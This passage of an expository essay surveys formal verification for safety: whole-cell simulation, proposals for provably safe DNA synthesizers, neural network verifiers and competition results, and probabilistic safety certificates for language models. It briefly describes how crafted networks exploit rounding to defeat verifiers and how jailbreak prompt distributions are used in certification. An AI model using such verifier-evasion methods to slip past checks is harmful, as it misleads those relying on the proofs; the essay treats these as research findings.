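Four years later the same laboratory simulated the whole cell cycle in three dimensions, including DNA replication and cell division. Yates (2026), in *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, reports that simulating the 105-minute cycle took six days on two graphics processors, one for DNA replication and the other for everything else. Over repeated runs, the length of the simulated cycle was on average within two minutes of the real one.

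The match is remarkable, but it is a weaker test than it sounds because, as Yates notes, the team repeatedly used experimental results to refine the simulation. *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, 2026) used imaging data to constrain the cell's growth, so that growth is not purely a prediction. The simulation also reproduced other measurements, including the number of ribosomes and how long the cell's RNA messages last.

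The model also averaged over the movements within each molecule instead of following individual atoms. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* describes a finer-grained model of the same cell, with 7,193 proteins and 34,693 smaller molecules. To keep the computing manageable, this model has about half the diameter of a real cell, and so about an eighth of the volume. It includes only the small molecules for which the method already had parameters.

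Taking six days to simulate 105 minutes is about 80 times slower than real time. A human cell has around 20,000 protein-coding genes and tens of thousands of times the volume of the simulated cell, and a body has tens of trillions of cells that affect one another. Faster computers would help simulate larger systems, but they wouldn't provide the missing measurements.

Even a perfect simulation of a cell would not be a proof. Thornburg and colleagues point out that chance makes every simulated cell different, so one run shows only one possible course of the cell's life. Proving that the cell never does something would require an invariant or a bound that covers every run.

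### Should a DNA machine have to prove that its product is safe?

Laboratories order DNA made by machines that build any sequence a customer types in. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that such machines should not operate without a proof of safety, so that nobody could use AI to design and make a biological weapon. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues including Tegmark and Omohundro, gives a related example as part of a general plan for AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees. An AI system would verify that the risk of harmful uses of each sequence stays below a "conservatively specified bound". The specification is to reject sequences that could help produce pathogens or poisons and accept those that could benefit people. The system model describes the relationship between molecular structure and disease.

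Zac Hatfield-Dodds, the speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, thinks proving DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He says about 40% of the RNA in the human body is still unknown and that the proof would also need quantum chemistry. Another critic, Andrew Dickson, argues that predicting how a new virus affects people requires simulating the virus and an entire human body. If he is right, the simulations of the minimal cell show how far away such a proof is.

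Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied to both in *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* (Ammann, 2025). She argues that a guarantee doesn't need an exact prediction. To show that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in, without calculating how often a patient will cough. She accepts that this test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and that the wider defence system she sketches around it is beyond current capabilities.

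Her general point is correct, as the bound on solutions of the Lorenz equations showed. But those equations are given, while here the bound has to be true of human biology. Suppose a virus has 10 proteins and a cell has 2,500 kinds of protein on its surface, which makes 25,000 pairs. If we bound the total risk by adding up the risks of all the pairs, keeping it below one in a million requires an average risk per pair below one in 25 billion. No experiment can directly measure a probability that small, so it would have to come from a theory of how proteins interact, with guaranteed error bounds of its own.

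The bound would also have to cover every way of doing harm. A poison can kill without infecting any cells, so a proof about infection would not meet the specification of Dalrymple and colleagues, which includes toxic substances. Rejecting more sequences makes a bound safer, but rejecting nearly all of them makes the machine useless. In the comments under Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that useful, sound bounds are feasible, and says he would love to see a demonstration project. Another commenter objects that the proposal was less than a year old, which excuses the lack of a demonstration but gives no reason to expect one for biology.

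Omohundro gives a different defence in the same comments. He writes that he and Tegmark "certainly weren't proposing" an automatic system to determine which sequences are safe. They had assumed a list of approved sequences, drawn up by something like a biosafety board, and wanted the machine to refuse everything else. This is a much more modest idea than a proof that a product is safe for humans, which is how the critics had understood the paper and which is close to what the example in Dalrymple and colleagues describes. It can also be specified in a line:

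> For every sequence *q*: if the machine makes *q*, then *q* is on the approved list.

A machine that never makes anything would satisfy this requirement, so a second would be that it must make approved sequences on request. Both requirements concern a program that compares an order with a list, and neither involves disease or the human body. The methods used to verify seL4 could prove that such a program applies its rule to every order.

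Dalrymple and colleagues list building DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens as a task that doesn't need a complex specification. This is plausible for the software. But the claim also covers the hardware, so the proof has to assume that nobody has altered the machine and that the chemistry produces the sequence the program specified. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest sensors that detect tampering and erase the machine's cryptographic keys, but an inspector would still have to confirm that the machine in the laboratory matches the one in the proof.

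A list of prohibited sequences allows most research but gives no assurance about anything that isn't on it. A list of approved sequences is more cautious, but it stops any experiment with a new sequence until somebody approves that sequence. DNA has four letters, so there are about 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of only 100 letters, and no board could review them all in advance. The board would have to judge the risk of each new sequence from experiments and from what biologists know about similar ones.

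## How are neural networks verified, and how large can they be?

The file that holds a neural network contains all of its equations and every number in them, whereas nobody has the equations for a living cell. A verifier can therefore reason about the network itself instead of a simplified description. But the file may contain millions or billions of numbers, and because they were set automatically during training, no engineer can explain why the network works or suggest an invariant.

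A network passes numbers through layers of *units*. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. In most verification research this function is the *ReLU* ("rectified linear unit"), which outputs the larger of zero and its input. The weights and constants are the network's *parameters*.

The question for the verifier has a fixed form:

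> For every input *x* in a set *D*, does the output *f*(*x*) satisfy a condition *P*?

For an image classifier, *D* might contain every image that differs from a certain photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel, and *P* might be that "stop sign" still gets the highest score. This is an example of *local robustness*, which means that a network gives the same answer for every input within a stated distance of a given one. Most of the research is about this property, which may or may not be the right one to prove.

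### Why the worst case is hard

A ReLU unit has two phases. If its total is positive, the unit is active and passes the total on unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. Once every unit's phase is fixed, the network is a linear function, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, can determine whether any input breaks the condition. An algorithm can therefore settle any question of this kind about a ReLU network by checking each combination of phases, whereas no algorithm can settle all such questions about hybrid systems. But a network with *n* units has up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

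Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the verification problem is NP-complete. This means that a violation is easy to check once found, but a method that was fast on every network could also be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

One can see why by turning such a puzzle into a network. Take a formula made of clauses like "*a* or *b* or not *c*", and ask whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true, as a SAT solver would. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then the unit

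> ReLU(1 − *a* − *b* − (1 − *c*))

outputs 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. With one unit for each clause, the outputs add up to 0 exactly when the whole formula is true. A network also accepts fractions as inputs, so it needs two more units for each variable to rule these out. The quantity ReLU(*a*) − ReLU(2*a* − 1) is zero when *a* is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Anyone who can tell whether both sums can be zero at once has solved the puzzle.

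NP-completeness describes the worst case, and particular networks may be much easier to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest that included 100 networks built from random formulas like this, with up to 100 variables each. Four of the thirteen tools gave the right answer on all 100.

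### Bounds and branches

Consider a network with two inputs, *x* and *y*, each between 0 and 1, and two units:

> output = ReLU(*x* − *y*) + ReLU(*y* − *x*)

The claim to prove is that the output is always below 1.5.

The method that needs the least computation is to pass intervals through the network, as in the interval arithmetic that physicists use. Since *x* − *y* is between −1 and 1, each unit outputs a value between 0 and 1, so the total is at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the claim, because it doesn't take into account that the two units can never be active together.

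The verifier can instead split the problem into cases. If *x* is at least *y*, the second unit outputs zero and the total is *x* − *y*, which is at most 1. If *y* is larger, the total is *y* − *x*, which is also at most 1. So the output never exceeds 1, and the claim is true. One split determined the phase of both units, so the verifier had to check only two cases instead of four.

A third method keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. Suppose a unit's total *z* lies between *l* and *u*, where *l* is negative and *u* is positive. The graph of the ReLU between those points lies on or below the straight line joining its ends:

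> ReLU(*z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*)

Here *l* is −1 and *u* is 1, so the two units are at most (*x* − *y* + 1)/2 and (*y* − *x* + 1)/2. These linear bounds add up to exactly 1 because *x* and *y* cancel, so they prove the claim without splitting.

These bounds can be too loose to prove a true claim. For example, another network might add *x* and *y* to this output and halve the result, which gives the larger of *x* and *y*. Its largest possible value is 1, but intervals give a bound of 2, and linear bounds give (*x* + *y* + 1)/2, which can be as high as 1.5. Neither proves that the result stays below 1.2, so the verifier has to split the problem into two cases. When *x* is at least *y*, the formula simplifies to *x*, which is at most 1, and the other case works the same way with *y*.

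*Branch and bound* combines the two ideas. The verifier computes linear bounds and stops if they prove the property. Otherwise it picks a unit whose phase is still undecided, splits the problem into two branches, one with the unit active and one with it inactive, and computes new bounds for each. It continues until it has proved every branch, found a violation or run out of time. Many units never need a split because their totals stay positive or stay negative for every input in *D*, and there are more such units when *D* is smaller.

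We can also split the input ranges. Halving the ranges of *x* and *y* gives four boxes, and plain intervals give a bound of 1 in each. Splitting works well for networks with a handful of inputs, but a colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving each range would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

The most successful verifier, α,β-CROWN, relies on linear bounds. Each ReLU needs a line below it as well as one above. Any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, so the program adjusts the slopes to make the final bound as tight as possible. It also uses the condition that defines each split, such as "*x* is at least *y*", when it calculates the bounds. Graphics processors let it work on many branches at once.

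### The ACAS Xu networks

Until 2017, specialised tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Katz and colleagues tried their method on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU units and takes five inputs that describe two aircraft. It outputs either "clear of conflict" or one of four turns.

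Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, extends the simplex method. It lets its trial solution temporarily violate the ReLU rule, then repairs the violations one at a time. Only if the repairs don't work does it split on a unit, which means checking the unit's active and inactive cases separately. Katz and colleagues found that the search could ignore many of the units. They proved, for example, that the network always advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does when it is close and on a collision course. They also proved local robustness around some inputs.

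These networks have since become a standard test, with ten properties that make 186 problems. The original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, according to Ladner and colleagues. The tools proved that the prototype networks satisfied the stated property in 139 problems and found violations in the other 47. A proof covers only the advice at a single moment, and whether the aircraft then miss each other also depends on how they move.

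### The 2026 competition

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the previous year's contest, which had 8 teams and 16 regular sets of problems. The 2026 contest had 13 tools and 24 regular sets containing 3,373 problems. All the tools ran on rented computers of equal cost. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150.

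α,β-CROWN won by solving 3,164 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 violations. A newcomer called Vibecheck was close behind with 3,108. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, came third with 2,679. A deliberately simple tool, which looks for a violation, then tries linear bounds and never splits, solved 1,551. So almost half of the problems needed no branching at all.

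These are α,β-CROWN's results on some of the sets:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 45 |
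| Photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 200 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 18 |

The 94% figure depends a lot on the choice of problems. Nearly a third of them concern the tiny sentence classifier, and without those the share falls to 91%. The competing teams also proposed many of the problems and voted on which would count. Some sets leave out easy cases, which lowers the score, but every set has to be small enough to finish in a reasonable time, which raises it. The figure is therefore not the chance of successfully verifying a network in actual use.

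The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16, an image classifier, is by far the largest network in the contest, yet α,β-CROWN proved every property in its set. Some of these properties allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most units in a fixed phase. The traffic-sign networks are about a hundred times smaller, but no tool proved anything about them. These networks round their internal values to +1 or −1, so a tiny change in the input can flip a value from one to the other.

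Other sets use small networks, but the properties to be checked cover every state a machine can be in, not just those near one example. One set contains neural networks that serve as safety certificates for control systems, like the barrier functions for cars. These networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and between two and six inputs. α,β-CROWN proved six of the twelve certificates correct and refuted the other six.

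Another set of problems is about keeping a small drone stable, and α,β-CROWN settled all 80. The set makes this possible by replacing the equations of flight with a small network trained to imitate them, so the proofs apply to that network rather than to a real drone.

### When the verifier is wrong

When a verifier reports that a property fails, it supplies an input that violates the property, and anyone can check the result by running the network on that input. But when it reports that a property holds, the only thing to check is usually the verifier's own code, which may be long, complicated and heavily optimised for speed. Most network verifiers have no small proof-checking kernel like Lean's, so the whole program is part of the trusted base.

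Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid violation. α,β-CROWN did so once and NeuralSAT 94 times. Agate had 955 such failures, which its author blames mostly on a last-minute bug in the code that writes out violations. Vibecheck, which an AI system mostly wrote, had none.

However, the organisers can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a violation or they know the right answer in advance. One entrant, SobolBox, samples many inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports that the property holds if it finds no violation. This is testing rather than proof, and its author describes the verdicts as unsound. The competition still credited SobolBox with 204 proofs because nobody found a violation in those cases, so the scores can include guesses as well as proofs.

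The competition now includes networks with hidden violations that ordinary searches tend to miss, so that the organisers know some of the answers. In the long run they want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check, as Lean does.

### Training networks to be provable

Engineers can also train a network to be easier to verify. In *certified training*, the computer calculates bounds on the network's outputs for all images close to each training image, and adjusts the weights whenever those bounds allow a wrong answer. The network learns to give right answers that even crude bounds can confirm. But it can't rely on fine detail that would help it tell a cat from a dog, so it makes more mistakes on ordinary images.

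Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers with a recent version of this method, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. "Provably correct" is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proved locally robust. The permitted change is the most that each colour value may change, on a scale from 0 to 255. These are four of the six results.

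| Images, permitted change | Network | Correct | Provably correct | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels | normal | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | normal | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 level | normal | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Ordinary networks correctly classify well over 95% of the images in CIFAR-10, which has only ten categories. Networks trained to allow proofs against a change of 2 levels, which a person would hardly see, make about three times as many errors, and a third of the images still have no proof. Raising the limit to 8 levels lowers accuracy by another 26 points, so the classifier is wrong 43% of the time. Guarantees for a third of its answers would not make up for that error rate in a commercial product.

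The wide network is more accurate than the normal one, but the verifier proved it robust on fewer images. It could still be just as robust, because the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of the images. The true share of robust images could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%. The 1,433 undecided images alone took more than 16 days of computing. Kaulen argues that verification is becoming a bottleneck for this research, because better training is of little use if the guarantees take too much computing to establish.

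### Guarantees from sampling

*Randomized smoothing* avoids looking inside the network. To classify an image, a program makes many copies, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes a vote. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in each colour value. Suppose the winning class gets a share *p* of the votes in the long run. If an attacker moves the image by a distance *r*, this share can fall, but not below

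> Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ)

where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than *t*, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. The reason is that noise around the original image and noise around the altered one overlap heavily, so a class that wins most of the first votes must also win many of the second. The class keeps its majority while this lower limit is above one half, which is true for every distance below

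> radius = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or 1.16. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values, which run from 0 to 1. A change of distance 1 could take a single colour value from 0 to 1 or, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a small image, alter each by about 5 levels out of 255.

The formula is a theorem, but the program can only estimate *p* from a sample. Suppose it runs 1,000 noisy copies and they all get the same label. If *p* were below 0.993, this would happen less than once in a thousand times. So the program can certify a radius of 1.23 with 99.9% confidence, but not with certainty, even for a simple image. A verifier based on bounds has no such risk of sampling error.

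This method's main advantage is that it works for a network of any size and design, provided there is enough computing power to run it. Classifying one image may take thousands of runs, and noise with σ = 0.5 hides much of the picture, so accuracy suffers here too. The guarantee covers the voting system, not the original network, which may still change its answer if one pixel changes.

### Real numbers and computer numbers

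The worked example used exact real numbers. Computers round, so the network that runs is not exactly the function in the proof. The difference is usually tiny, but researchers have shown that it can be used to defeat verifiers.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes two earlier attacks. Zombori and colleagues exploited rounding errors in the optimisation software that some verifiers rely on. Jia and Rinard exploited cases where the verifier and the running network use different numerical precision. A verifier can address the first problem by rounding its bounds outwards, as interval arithmetic does, and engineers can address the second by using the same precision for the proof and the network.

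Szász and colleagues found a problem that these repairs don't fix. Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. In the usual double precision, a computer that starts with 2⁵³, adds 1 and then subtracts 2⁵³ can get 0, because the format can't store 2⁵³ + 1 exactly. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 1. Graphics processors divide long sums among many small processors, so the order depends on the hardware and software and can change from one run to the next.

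The team built networks that detect such differences and change their answers accordingly. These networks are harmless in exact arithmetic, so a verifier correctly certifies them, but on one kind of computer they give wrong answers for most inputs. None of the verifiers the team tested detected the problem. The team argues that a proof has to account for the computer that will run the network, which they expect to be much harder. They mention *fixed-point arithmetic*, in which every number has the same number of decimal places, as a promising alternative because it firmly limits the rounding error.

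An error in the seventh digit poses little risk to someone who trained the network honestly and whose proof leaves a comfortable margin, but it is more of a concern for someone who downloaded the network from a stranger.

Rounding has also caused problems in the competition. In earlier years the organisers accepted a violation even if it missed the stated limits slightly, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both answers could count as correct. Since 2026 the input has to meet the limits exactly. If the output breaks the condition only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool still gets its points, but its answer no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues admit that in the closest cases the verdict still depends on the software that runs the network.

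### Transformers and language models

Language models such as Claude and GPT are *transformers*, a type of network that contains *attention*. For each word, attention calculates scores that express how relevant the other words are, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average. The step from scores to weights is the *softmax*. With two scores *s* and *t*, the first weight is:

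> *e*ˢ/(*e*ˢ + *e*ᵗ)

If both scores lie between −1 and 1, this attention weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. Interval arithmetic bounds the top and bottom of the fraction separately, so it gives an upper bound of 3.69, even though the weight can never exceed 1. Better methods avoid this mistake, but attention also multiplies the weights by other quantities that depend on the same words, and the errors build up from layer to layer. If each layer made the bounds twice as wide as they should be, they would be 4,096 times too wide after 12 layers.

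In the worst case, transformers with ReLU units are at least as hard to verify as ordinary ReLU networks, because they can contain such a network. Fixing every ReLU as active or inactive makes an ordinary ReLU network linear but does not do the same for a transformer, so a verifier may have to keep splitting the problem into cases indefinitely. Researchers are still looking for better bounds, for example in *Vertex-Softmax* (2026), which is about optimising the softmax exactly, and in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026).

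The competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and they classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. α,β-CROWN proved local robustness for 123 of 200 cases when each colour value could change by one level. A tool called ACT reported all 200 cases as robust, but it gave ten wrong answers on other sets. A tool that wrongly certified everything would probably have got the same score on this set, because its designers had removed nearly all the images for which they could find a violation.

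Another set includes transformers in image generators, with networks of up to 68 million parameters. α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the set's 21 problems, though only five inputs vary in them.

The sentence classifier in the competition shows how people have dealt with language so far. It is meant to recognise, for example, when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with 128 hidden units classifies the list. The verifier examines only this small network, so the language model is part of the trusted base. For each sentence, the designers generated rewordings, converted them to numbers and drew a box around the results. A proof covers everything in the box, but another rewording may fall outside it, and a violation may be a list of numbers that no sentence produces.

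Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied a verifier to parts of GPT-2, a language model from 2019 whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. Researchers who want to understand such a model often train a simpler network to imitate one of its layers, then study the imitation. The verifier calculated a proven limit on how far the imitation could differ from the layer when words in a sentence are replaced with synonyms. The imitations were fairly close in the early layers, but in later layers both the proven limit and the worst difference the team found were much larger. Training the imitation with verification in mind reduced the proven limit for one layer by about 90%.

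This guarantee covers only one layer of the language model at a time. Current verifiers can't follow a set of sentences through all of GPT-2, so Ladner and Althoff built a separate region of possible values at each layer, based on what the model produced for the sentences they tried. Even a perfect verifier could not have proved GPT-2 robust to synonyms in general, because the model's next-word prediction changed in 21% of the cases where they replaced a single word.

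The language models that people use today are far larger. Companies often keep the size secret, but Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released openly in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the largest network in the vision transformer set. Verifiers have progressed from a limit of 20 units to VGG-16, so the 7,000-fold gap may not be impossible to close. But the proofs about VGG-16 cover small changes to one picture and a single answer. A language model runs again for every word it writes, and each word becomes part of the next input. A proof about a 1,000-word reply would have to account for all the texts that the model could have written.

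## Can we state what a neural network should do?

Even a verifier that could handle a language model of any size would need a specification to check it against. Nobody has one for most networks, and that is usually why people trained a network. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* that specifying the right answers by hand is no easier than programming the solution directly. For example, a programmer who could write "this image contains a pedestrian" as a formula over pixels could run that formula instead of a network.

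A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million numbers, and it is hard to define a pedestrian in terms of them. A pedestrian may be a child half hidden by a parked van or a man carrying a mattress, but a life-sized poster of a footballer is not a pedestrian. Engineers therefore collect images that people have labelled and train a network to reproduce the labels. The labels are then the only specification, and they cover only the collected images.

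In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) argue that AI complicates both the specification and the system model. They think it may be impossible to write a specification for a learned component when its task resembles the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person. On a lecture slide, Seshia asks, "How do you specify 'a car'?" The system model is difficult because the network is large and may keep learning after the proof, and because engineers may not even be able to list the variables that matter in city traffic.

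### What local robustness leaves out

Most proofs about image networks use local robustness instead of a definition of the correct label. A network is locally robust around an image if it gives every nearby image the same label, but that label can be wrong. If a network labels a photograph of a pedestrian "road", a verifier may be able to prove that it labels every nearby image "road" too, and a network that labels everything "road" is robust around every image.

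Requiring robustness on every possible image would make the network useless. Suppose each pixel is a number from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the network's answer must stay the same whenever every pixel changes by at most 0.05. Twenty such changes can turn any image into any other, so the network would have to give every image the same answer. A useful specification must let the answer change somewhere, and deciding where would still require a definition of a pedestrian.

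The distance also has little to do with what people see. If the camera moves and a thin white line on a black background shifts by one pixel, some pixels go from 0 to 1 and others from 1 to 0. This is the largest change possible, though a person would hardly notice it. Rain, dusk and a new viewpoint also change many pixels a lot. Geng and colleagues ask whether an image should count as similar to a cropped copy of itself, or a sentence to one that differs by a synonym, and nobody has a general answer.

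They measured the problem on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. For every digit, even the two most similar images were well over 0.05 apart, and 0.05 was the largest change that the 2021 verification competition allowed. The neighbourhoods of the training images therefore contained none of the test images, and a proof of robustness around every training image would not cover newly written digits. Larger neighbourhoods don't solve this, because they include images that the network misclassifies. In one case, changing the pixels of a 1 by up to 0.2 made the network classify it as an 8.

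### Keeping an aircraft on the runway

Seshia and colleagues recommend specifying the behavior of the whole vehicle instead of the network. For example, engineers can require the vehicle to keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves, and they can state this requirement without referring to pixels.

Researchers have tried this on a network, often called TaxiNet, that steers a taxiing Cessna using a camera on its wing. Let *p* be the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres, positive on one side and negative on the other. The runway extends 10 metres each way, so the specification is short:

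> G(−10 ≤ *p* ≤ 10)

The network looks at each image and estimates *p* and the heading *θ*, the angle in degrees between the aircraft's direction and the runway's. A simple rule then sets the steering angle:

> *φ* = −0.74*p* − 0.44*θ*

An aircraft that is 5 metres off centre and pointing straight ahead steers 3.7 degrees back towards the middle, provided the estimates are right.

The proof still has to deal with images, because the steering depends on what the camera shows. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established way to describe mathematically the range of images a system may meet in the real world. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Sydney Katz (not the Katz of Reluplex), Corso and colleagues addressed this problem by training a second network, a *generator*, to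 stand in for the camera. The generator takes a position, a heading and two extra numbers, and produces an image of the runway. The extra numbers account for other variation, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view.

The team trained the generator on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway and shrunk to 8 by 16 grey pixels. They fed the generator's output into the steering network. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128, few enough for a verifier to split their ranges into small pieces.

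They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier bounded the steering angles that could result, and they used these bounds to work out which cells the aircraft could reach next. An aircraft that starts on the runway with a reasonably small heading error provably stays on it. If it starts within 10 degrees of straight, it is near the centre line after 16 seconds and remains there. The analysis was inconclusive for some starts near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has no room to turn.

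These results hold only for images that the generator can produce, so the engineers still have to ask whether the camera will ever show anything else. Sydney Katz and colleagues measured how far each training image was from the closest image the generator could draw. This exposed a bad generator that drew the runway only as it looks between dashes. But the training images all came from the same stretch of simulated runway, so the test can't show what happens in the rain or at another airport. The team left other weather and times of day to later work. They also excluded extreme values of the two extra numbers, because these often produced images with odd artefacts.

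Earlier researchers had found sequences of small disturbances to the image that made a network steer a taxiing plane off the runway. That doesn't contradict the proof, because the generator doesn't produce images with such disturbances. Local robustness covers them, but it doesn't cover skid marks or changes in the light. A generator can cover skid marks if its training images include them.

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) tightens the bounds by analysing two time steps together. In one taxiing test with cells twice as wide and twice as high, only this method proved the aircraft safe, though the proof still depends on the generator.

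### Taking the specification from the network

Geng and colleagues looked for a specification inside the network instead. For each digit, they recorded an *activation pattern*, meaning which ReLU units were active, and which inactive, for at least 99% of its training images. The claim to verify is that the network labels every input with the pattern for 1 as a 1, however far that input is from any training image.

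A verifier proved this, and 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1 (84%) matched the pattern, up from none. At a threshold of 95%, the pattern includes more units and only 456 of the images match. At 100%, 1,124 images match, but the pattern is so loose that one input can match the patterns for two digits.

The team also added patterns to ordinary robustness proofs for seven colour photographs on which the network was known not to be robust. When they considered only inputs that matched the pattern, they could prove three of the seven safe at ten times the usual distance, but only against one particular wrong label.

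The weakness of this method is that the specification comes from the network it is meant to check. If the network had learned to treat some sevens as ones, the pattern for 1 would probably include them. Geng and colleagues show a test image labelled 7 that matches a verified pattern for 1, although they consider such images ambiguous to people as well. Random specks might also match, and the theorem would then guarantee that the network classifies them as a 1. The proof shows that the network is consistent, which is useful but much weaker than showing that it is correct.

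Activation patterns may work better as runtime monitors. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024), a follow-up, describes earlier work by Lukina and colleagues that used them to detect unfamiliar inputs while a network was running. The machine could then slow down or call for a person, without anyone having to define what made the input unfamiliar.

### Certificates for language models

For language models, researchers have mostly stopped trying to guarantee behavior on every input and instead aim for nearly every input from a stated source. *Lumos* (2025) gives a typical specification: for prompts drawn from a distribution designed to elicit harm, the response is safe with probability at least 0.99. The distribution is a procedure for producing random prompts, which might combine one of 50 dangerous requests with one of 200 ways to disguise it. The certifier draws prompts independently,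 counts the safe responses and calculates a range that contains the true probability with, say, 95% confidence.

As with the 300 virtual patients for insulin pumps, if all 300 sampled responses were safe, the certifier could claim with 95% confidence that at least 99% of responses are safe. Like randomized smoothing, this method works for a network of any size.

Certificates can also establish that a language model is unsafe. For each prompt, *BEAVER* (2025) calculates proven bounds on the probability that the model will behave in a given way. A language model gives a probability for every possible next word, so a program can add up the probabilities of whole replies. If the replies examined so far have a total probability of 0.7, including 0.2 for replies that leak private data, the probability of a leak is between 0.2 and 0.5. The study tested five language models on 300 prompts drawn for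 each task. With 95% confidence, each model was risky on at least 42% of the hostile prompts about privacy. The study counted prompts as safe when the bounds were inconclusive, so the true share may be higher.

Somebody also has to decide which responses are safe. Reading them all is slow, so developers often use another language model as a judge, but the judge makes mistakes too. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) bounds how often the judge is wrong, using theorems about how much worse a learned rule can do on new data than on a sample. The bound can cover hostile prompts, including one set made up entirely of attempts to get past a model's safety training. But it holds only for one combination of language model, sampling settings, system prompt and distribution of prompts. Changing any of these requires a new calculation with newly labelled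 examples.

An attacker can use prompts from outside the distribution, so a certificate over known tricks gives no limit on what happens when someone invents a new one. Even the known tricks may be enough, because if 1% of the prompts succeed, a person who tries 1,000 of them can expect ten successes. These certificates are best suited to ordinary use, where future prompts resemble current ones and an occasional failure does little damage.

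### Proofs from a network's inner workings

Programmers prove things about code by understanding it. *Mechanistic interpretability* tries to understand networks in a similar way, by working out what algorithm their weights carry out. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether such understanding makes proofs shorter. Their task had an exact specification: given four whole numbers from 0 to 63, output the largest. They trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one layer and no ReLU units, which were right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

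There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million, so a computer can prove the accuracy by trying them all. With ten numbers per input instead of four, there would be over a billion billion, so the team looked for a shorter proof.

The networks give more attention to larger numbers and then copy what they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention by about 3.4. The hardest inputs are therefore ones like 50, 49, 49, 49. The 50 gets 3.4 times as much attention as each 49, but there are three 49s, so the 50's share is only 3.4/6.4, or about 53%.

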